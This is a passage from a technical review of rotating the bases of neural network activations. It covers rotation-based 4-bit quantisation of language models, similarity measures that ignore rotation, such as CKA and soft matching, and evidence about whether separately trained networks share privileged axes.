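In QuaRot's tests, these extra steps added only about 7% to the time for an MLP's last matrix multiplication in LLaMA-2 7B. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a higher figure for another implementation, about a quarter of the time for that multiplication when processing 2,048 or more tokens. It also reports that 10 of 42 popular open models have at least one layer whose width doesn't fit QuaRot's stored Hadamard matrices, so QuaRot can't rotate that layer in one piece.

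Rotating smaller blocks separately takes less computation. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives the computation as proportional to d log b for d coordinates in blocks of b, instead of d log d. But an outlier then spreads only within its own block.

### Equivalent models with different rounding errors

In exact arithmetic, any rotation of the residual stream gives the same model. To find out whether the choice matters after rounding, the researchers behind QuaRot replaced the Hadamard matrix folded into the weights with a random orthogonal matrix, and kept the run-time rotations as they were. They rounded the weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

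| LLaMA-2 model | Unquantised | 4 bits, Hadamard | 4 bits, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.47 | 6.10 | 7.45 |
| 13 billion | 4.88 | 5.40 | 5.84 |
| 70 billion | 3.32 | 3.79 | 4.07 |

In QuaRot's comparison, its perplexity on the smallest model was 8.37 with simple rounding of the weights, far better than SmoothQuant's 83.12. The figures in the table instead used GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. LLaMA-3 was harder to quantise. The perplexity of its 70-billion-parameter version rose from 2.86 to 6.66 even with Hadamard rotations, so rotating a model doesn't always make 4 bits enough.

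Xiang and Zhang traced the advantage of Hadamard matrices over random rotations to a few tokens with extremely large activations. For most tokens, both kinds of rotation reduced the rounding error by about the same amount. For the extreme tokens, random rotations made the error much larger, while Hadamard matrices reduced it slightly. In their setup, the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B was 7.96 with random rotations and 6.27 with Hadamard matrices. When they kept only the extreme tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits, the perplexity was 6.17 with either rotation.

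The sizes of the rotated values may explain this. If a token has one value of 1,000 and 4,095 values close to zero, a Hadamard matrix turns them into 4,096 values that are all close to 15.6 or −15.6, which a grid can represent almost exactly. A random rotation produces values of many sizes, up to about 60, and most of them fall between grid points.

Even rotations of the same kind can give different results. Liu and colleagues tested 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Average accuracy on reasoning tests differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. Random Hadamard matrices did better on the whole, but their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points.

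Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation to reduce the rounded model's prediction error, with the original weights frozen. An ordinary training step would turn the rotation R into a matrix that is no longer orthogonal, so they used the update

R′ = (I − αY/2)⁻¹(I + αY/2)R,

where α is the step size and Y is a matrix computed from the gradient that satisfies Yᵀ = −Y. The two factors in front of R together form an orthogonal matrix, so R′ is orthogonal too. After 100 steps on 800 text samples, the learned rotation did better than any of the 100 random ones. With 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values, the model's accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 66.9% before rounding.

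The best axes also depend on how the weights are rounded. *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (2026) reports that, at equal error, GPTQ needed a median of 0.15 fewer bits on randomly rotated axes than on the original axes, and 0.85 fewer than on the principal components. The principal components, which SliceGPT uses to delete coordinates, were thus the worst of the three for rounding. But when GPTQ rounded the weights in an order based on the activations, the original axes beat a random rotation in 27% of the layers.

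### Do outliers predict the damage?

The kurtosis of LLaMA-2 7B's activations was over 200 in many layers, and a random rotation reduced it to about 3 in every layer. Kurtosis therefore can't easily explain why some random rotations led to much better accuracy than others.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, found a similar problem when comparing optimisers. They trained language models with six optimisers until all the models of a given size had the same prediction error, then rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits without rotating them. The table shows average accuracy on three standard tests after rounding:

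| Optimiser | 760 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Scion | 53.7% | Not tested |
| PSGD | 52.1% | Not tested |
| Muon | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| SOAP | 46.2% | Not tested |

Models trained with Shampoo had the largest outliers, measured by the ratio of the largest value to the median, yet lost the least accuracy from rounding at most model sizes. Models trained with Muon had small outliers but lost much more accuracy. Neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after rounding.

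To explain this, Vlassis and colleagues split the error after each layer into the error inherited from earlier layers, the new error from rounding, and their interaction. The inherited error was by far the largest part in nearly all cases. Suppose each layer of one network adds an error of 1 and halves the error it inherits. After three layers, the error is 1.75. If each layer of another network adds only 0.5 but doubles the inherited error, the error after three layers is 3.5. Outliers affect the new error in each layer, but not necessarily how much later layers amplify it. Muon's linear layers amplified errors the most, while Shampoo's and AdamW's amplified them the least.

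These results complicate the case for choosing an optimiser that avoids outliers. SOAP reduced outliers in He and colleagues' experiments and worked well at 8 bits with a modified architecture. Here it did best at 50 million parameters but worst at 760 million, so the ranking also depends on model size. Rotation can still help, because reducing the error each layer adds leaves less for later layers to amplify.

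### Rounding during training

Training can also include the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. Vlassis and colleagues trained models this way, with Hadamard rotations of the weights and inputs. At 1.5 billion parameters, the models scored only 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, across the three optimisers tested. Rotation can still help when the weights have adapted to rounding. In *SQuAT*'s (2026) experiments with a small LLaMA-3.2 model, removing the rotations still raised perplexity by 0.42 to 1.65 after a billion tokens of training with rounding.

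Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked where outliers appear during 4-bit training. The number format they used gives each small block of values its own scale, which limits how far an outlier's effect reaches. The largest values moved between channels early in training and later settled in a small set of them. Dong and colleagues therefore periodically identified those channels and corrected their rounding errors. With this correction and higher precision for a few sensitive operations, the prediction error of a model with 1.3 billion parameters was 0.58% higher than with 16-bit training, down from 0.94%.

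Researchers attribute many of the outliers to specific operations, such as SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the two sets of weights for a neuron become similar, its output grows roughly with the square of its input. These outliers arise inside the MLP, where the axes are already privileged, so they don't need the same explanation as outliers in the residual stream.

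### Vision transformers and chips

Sun and colleagues convert a vision transformer's LayerNorms into RMSNorms so that they can fold a Hadamard rotation into its weights. With 3-bit weights and activations, their small vision transformer reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method and 81.4% without quantisation. But they also used a new training objective and replaced GELU with ReLU, so the improvement over earlier methods doesn't measure the effect of the rotation alone.

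Rotation can also allow simpler hardware. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) describes a chip design that uses a single step size for each whole table of activations. Outliers made 8-bit rounding fail on a translation model with 60 million parameters. Folding a Hadamard rotation into the model's weights improved the ratio of signal to rounding noise by about 11 decibels in every layer, or about 12 times less noise power for the same signal, without changing the chip design. In a simulation of the chip, the 8-bit model translated five of ten sentences exactly as the original did, and Shashank judged the other five translations equally valid.

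## Ignoring shift, rotation and scale when comparing two networks

Researchers can compare two networks by recording each one's activations for the same inputs and scoring how similar the two sets of activations are. They choose which differences the score ignores, so it can be invariant to rotation even when both networks depend heavily on their axes.

### What each measure ignores

Four measures illustrate the choices. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of one network's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, then averages the correlations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between inputs' activation vectors, so the score is high when inputs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. Procrustes distance rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures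 the remaining distance. Soft matching pairs individual neurons.

Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of changes that researchers often want a measure to ignore. Here X is a table of activations, P reorders the neurons, Q is an orthogonal matrix, A is any invertible matrix, a is a positive number, and "+ b" means adding the vector b to every row.

| Change | New table | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Soft matching |
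|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | XP | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rotation | XQ | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Counts |
| Isotropic scaling | aX | Ignores | Ignores | Counts, unless we normalise first | Ignores |
| Translation | X + b | Ignores | Ignores | Counts, unless we centre first | Ignores |
| Invertible linear map | XA | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Affine map | XA + b | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Counts |

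Centring subtracts each neuron's average over all the inputs, so every column sums to zero. This removes a vector shift, because adding b to every row raises the average of neuron j by bⱼ, and centring subtracts that bⱼ again. Dividing the whole table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries removes isotropic scaling. The basic Procrustes distance includes neither step, but Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, apply both before using it.

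For centred tables X and Y, the most common version of CKA is

CKA = (XXᵀ · YYᵀ) / (|XXᵀ| |YYᵀ|),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bars give the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products. Rotating a network replaces X with XQ, and XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the score doesn't change.

### Three inputs and two neurons

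Suppose a layer with two neurons responds to three inputs. We copy the layer, then rotate the copy's activation vectors by about 53 degrees, double them and add (10, 20) to each.

| Input | Original | Turned | Turned and doubled | Turned, doubled and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (16, 28) |
| Second | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (−8, 6) | (2, 26) |
| Third | (−5, −5) | (1, −7) | (2, −14) | (12, 6) |

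Centring the last column gives the one before it. The dot products between its rows are four times the original ones, so −25 becomes −100 for the first and third inputs. The factor of four cancels in CKA, so the copy scores exactly 1. The Procrustes distance is 0 after centring and normalising.

Matching neurons gives a different answer. The original neurons have the values (5, 0, −5) and (0, 5, −5), while the copy's neurons, after centring, have (6, −8, 2) and (8, 6, −14). The better of the two possible pairings matches the first neurons with each other and the second neurons with each other, giving correlations of 0.28 and 0.82, an average of 0.55.

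Two other changes to the original show how the measures differ:

| Change to the original | CCA | CKA | Average correlation of matched neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, double and shift | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Swap the neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple the first neuron | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

In a ReLU layer, tripling a neuron's output does not change the network's output if the next layer divides it by three. This rescaling still lowers the CKA score, but it does not change correlations between neurons. So neither CKA nor Procrustes distance is invariant to exactly the changes that preserve a ReLU network's output.

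García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, adapt another method to these changes. The original method describes each activation vector by its cosine similarity to a set of reference vectors, so rotation and isotropic scaling don't affect the description. The adapted version first subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Shifts, reordering and a separate scale for each neuron then leave the description unchanged, but rotations no longer always leave it exactly unchanged. This adaptation improved results when they joined networks trained on different languages.

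### Whether to ignore every invertible map

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a version of CCA for neural networks in 2017. They argued that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing networks in 2019, disagreed. Klabunde and colleagues summarise the two main objections from Kornblith's group.

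One is that such a measure can't distinguish between networks when there are too few inputs. CCA is 1 in every row of the last table because it would be 1 for almost any two sets of activations of that size. After centring, each neuron is a list of three numbers that sum to zero. Any such list is a weighted sum of two others, unless those two are multiples of each other. Weighted sums of either network's two neurons can therefore reproduce both neurons of the other, whatever the networks compute. The same happens whenever a layer has more neurons than inputs and the activations have full rank, so comparing layers with 4,096 neurons would require more than 4,096 inputs.

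The other objection is that some linear maps change how a network trains and others don't. Suppose we store the parameters θ in new coordinates φ, with θ = Aφ. If g is the gradient for θ, the gradient for φ is Aᵀg, so a step of gradient descent on φ with learning rate η moves θ by −ηAAᵀg. This equals the ordinary step, −ηg, for every gradient only if AAᵀ is the identity, meaning A is orthogonal. This supports ignoring rotations but not a broader class of linear maps, and the argument is weaker for transformers trained with Adam.

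The method Raghu and colleagues used in practice discards the directions with the least variation before applying CCA. Stretching the activations can change which directions those are, so the method doesn't ignore every invertible map.

### The gap between two kinds of measure

Rotating a network doesn't change its CKA score, so even if the score is 1, we can't tell from it whether the network has a privileged basis. To test for one, we can match the neurons of two networks, randomly rotate one network, match them again and compare the scores. If nothing in the architecture, the starting weights or the training distinguished the axes, every rotated version of a network would be equally likely, and the rotation wouldn't change the matching score on average. A consistent drop is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. The score might not drop even if there is one, because two networks can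 each have a privileged basis without their neurons learning the same features.

Khosla and Williams designed soft matching for this kind of comparison. When the networks are the same size, it pairs neurons one to one, as Brown and colleagues did. When the sizes differ, it can split each neuron's weight among several partners, but every neuron in a network must have the same total weight.

Matching each neuron to its most similar partner can give misleading scores. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the two sets, and a larger network Z contains copies of all six. Under this method, X and Y both match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X.

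Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers while gradually rotating one of them. The pairs included ResNet20 networks trained from different starting points, a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and networks trained on different sets of pictures. In every case, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. Brown and colleagues found that neurons matched poorly between networks, which is compatible with this result because neurons can match better than rotated ones and still match badly.

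They also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 pictures. When they allowed any linear combination of a network's neurons to predict the brain responses, scores were similar across networks and brain regions. With soft matching, the classifiers fitted the ventral visual stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, better than two other visual pathways, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also attributes the lack of differences between pathways to measures that ignore rotation. However, each coordinate in a brain scan is a small volume containing many neurons, so a match doesn't mean that single brain cells have the same role as single artificial neurons.

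### Why networks might share axes

Khosla and Williams suggest that functions such as ReLU are responsible for the shared axes, because they act along the coordinate axes. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that shared axes also have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

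In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed one layer's soft-matching score with a reference network either up or down. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate than those pushed away from it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

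But that difference may not come from the axes. A network's soft-matching score can fall because the network represents different information, or rise because it copies useful features from the reference. Either would affect accuracy even if the choice of axes didn't matter. A cleaner test would keep the CKA score fixed and change only how well the neurons match.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for ReLU networks to share axes. Suppose an affine map that loses no information turns network A's values just before ReLU into network B's, and another such map does the same one layer later. In each network, the next layer's values change linearly with the values before ReLU, except for a bend wherever a neuron crosses zero. These maps can't create or remove bends, so the two networks' bends must coincide. The value before ReLU of each neuron in A that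 causes a bend must therefore be a multiple of that of a neuron in B.

This applies only to neurons that the network uses for the task, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of zero and the next layer gives the neuron nonzero weight. If every good solution needs at least 400 such neurons in a layer of 500, at least 80% of A's neurons in that layer must have a partner in B. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under similar conditions, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the earlier ones.

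The exact theorem assumes perfect agreement, which real networks don't reach, although other versions cover approximate agreement. When Godfrey and colleagues joined trained networks with a general linear layer, they kept nearly all the accuracy, but they lost noticeably more when they could only reorder and rescale neurons. Either the linear agreement was too loose for the theorem to guarantee a close match, or the networks had many neurons that the task didn't require. The theorem also covers only layers with a pointwise function, so it gives no reason to expect transformers to share axes in the residual stream.

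### Shared axes in language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families. They recorded each model's hidden states for 627 sentences. Using some of the sentences, they matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation between the matched coordinates on the rest.

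The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small (0.021) but appeared in all 12 comparisons. The highest correlation, 0.30, was with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different starting point, but the rotation reduced it by about as much as it reduced the others.

The original axes also matched brain scans better than rotated ones. In two experiments in which people read sentences, rotating the models lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. Every model did worse after rotation in both experiments. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best-matching rotation, which did better than the original axes. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical".

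The average doesn't show how many axes the models share. If 3% of the coordinates had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.25, and the rest had no preference for the original axes, the average would rise by about 0.02. A gap of this size could therefore come from a few outlier dimensions that respond to the same sentences in every model, or from a slight preference spread over all the coordinates.

### The claim of a uniformly random rotation

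*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by Jordan McCann, claims that separately trained transformers differ by a uniformly random rotation of the residual stream, which would rule out any such gap. McCann used one of the nine copies of Pythia-70m as a reference and fitted a Procrustes rotation R between it and each of the other eight, at seven places in the model. The average distance between R and the identity was 31.99, compared with √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation in the model's 512 dimensions.

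As noted earlier, a random reordering of the axes would give nearly the same distance. For any orthogonal matrix in d dimensions,

|R − I|² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries).

The diagonal entries of a random rotation matrix sum to about 0. The matrix for a random reordering has a 1 on the diagonal for each coordinate that stays in place. On average one coordinate does, so the distance is about 31.97. If the signs are also random, the average sum is 0 and the distance is again about 32.00.

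McCann also compared R's eigenvalues with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix all lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and a random rotation spreads them almost evenly around it. A random reordering of 512 coordinates does too, because it consists mostly of long cycles. A cycle of four coordinates has the eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i, and longer cycles space them more finely.

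The statistical test measured the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of angles, which was 0.0027. With these sample sizes, the usual threshold for a significant difference is about 0.02, and a random reordering would typically differ by less than 0.01. The reported p-value of 1.000 is therefore no evidence against a reordering.

A third check does rule out the possibility that the copies of Pythia-70m differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates. McCann searched for the permutation closest to each R, and the distance was still about 29.6. If R only reordered the axes, the distance would be 0. If it also reversed half the signs, a permutation without sign changes could still match the other half, so the distance would be at most √512, or about 22.6.

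That doesn't make the rotation uniformly random. McCann attributes the distance of 29.6 to chance, but a rough calculation suggests it is slightly too low for that. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in a row is about 0.135. Even if a permutation could select the largest entry in all 512 rows, those entries would add up to only 69, leaving a distance of √(1,024 − 138), or 29.8. The difference could come from up to about ten coordinates that matched one to one, but much of it could also come from a search that allowed sign changes.

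The fitting method can also make R look more random than the real relationship between the models. Activations vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and noise largely determines the fit in the directions where they vary little. The tests on R give every direction equal weight, so R could look like a random rotation even if the few most important directions matched closely.

### Reconstruction, features and outliers

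The rotated autoencoders' success is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a small transformer that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, similar autoencoders explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same means and covariances as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which the two networks' activations vary most.

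Comparing when individual features are active is a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for less than a fifth of the variance.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and compared the directions the autoencoders use to rebuild the activations. Without any rotation, the cosine similarity between each direction and its best match in another copy averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the copies differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions should have a similarity near 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of these barely moved during training. In that case, the high similarity would be weak evidence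 about the language models.

Other papers support the weaker claim that a rotation is a good approximation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a single rotation could align language models trained separately on different languages. After rotation at the eighth layer, the closest French item was the correct match for 98.1% of the English items. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares ways of transferring directions that steer a model's output. A rotation achieved 81% to 92% of the effect of the best linear map between language models and in tests with image models.

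That paper also explains why normalisation alone doesn't guarantee that two models differ by a rotation. RMSNorm restricts how we can rewrite one model without changing its output, but two separately trained models aren't necessarily rewritten versions of each other. They differ by a rotation only if both have learned the same angles between concepts. Even then, the rotation need not be uniformly random.

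Outlier dimensions are a reason to doubt that the map between two trained copies of a network is a uniformly random rotation. Such a rotation would spread one copy's outliers over all 512 coordinates, so the second copy couldn't have outlier dimensions of its own. If both copies have them, as trained transformers often do, the map must take large values on a few axes of one copy to large values on a few axes of the other.

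A few such coordinates would hardly affect McCann's tests. Ten exact matches would reduce the distance to the nearest permutation by only about 0.3, and would barely change the distance from the identity if the matches were at different positions in the two copies. Most of the residual stream could therefore differ by something close to a random rotation while a few axes corresponded. This would also fit the small gap de Varda and colleagues found between two copies of Pythia-160M, which a uniformly random rotation would not produce. Repeating their comparison without the outlier dimensions would show whether the models share any other axes.
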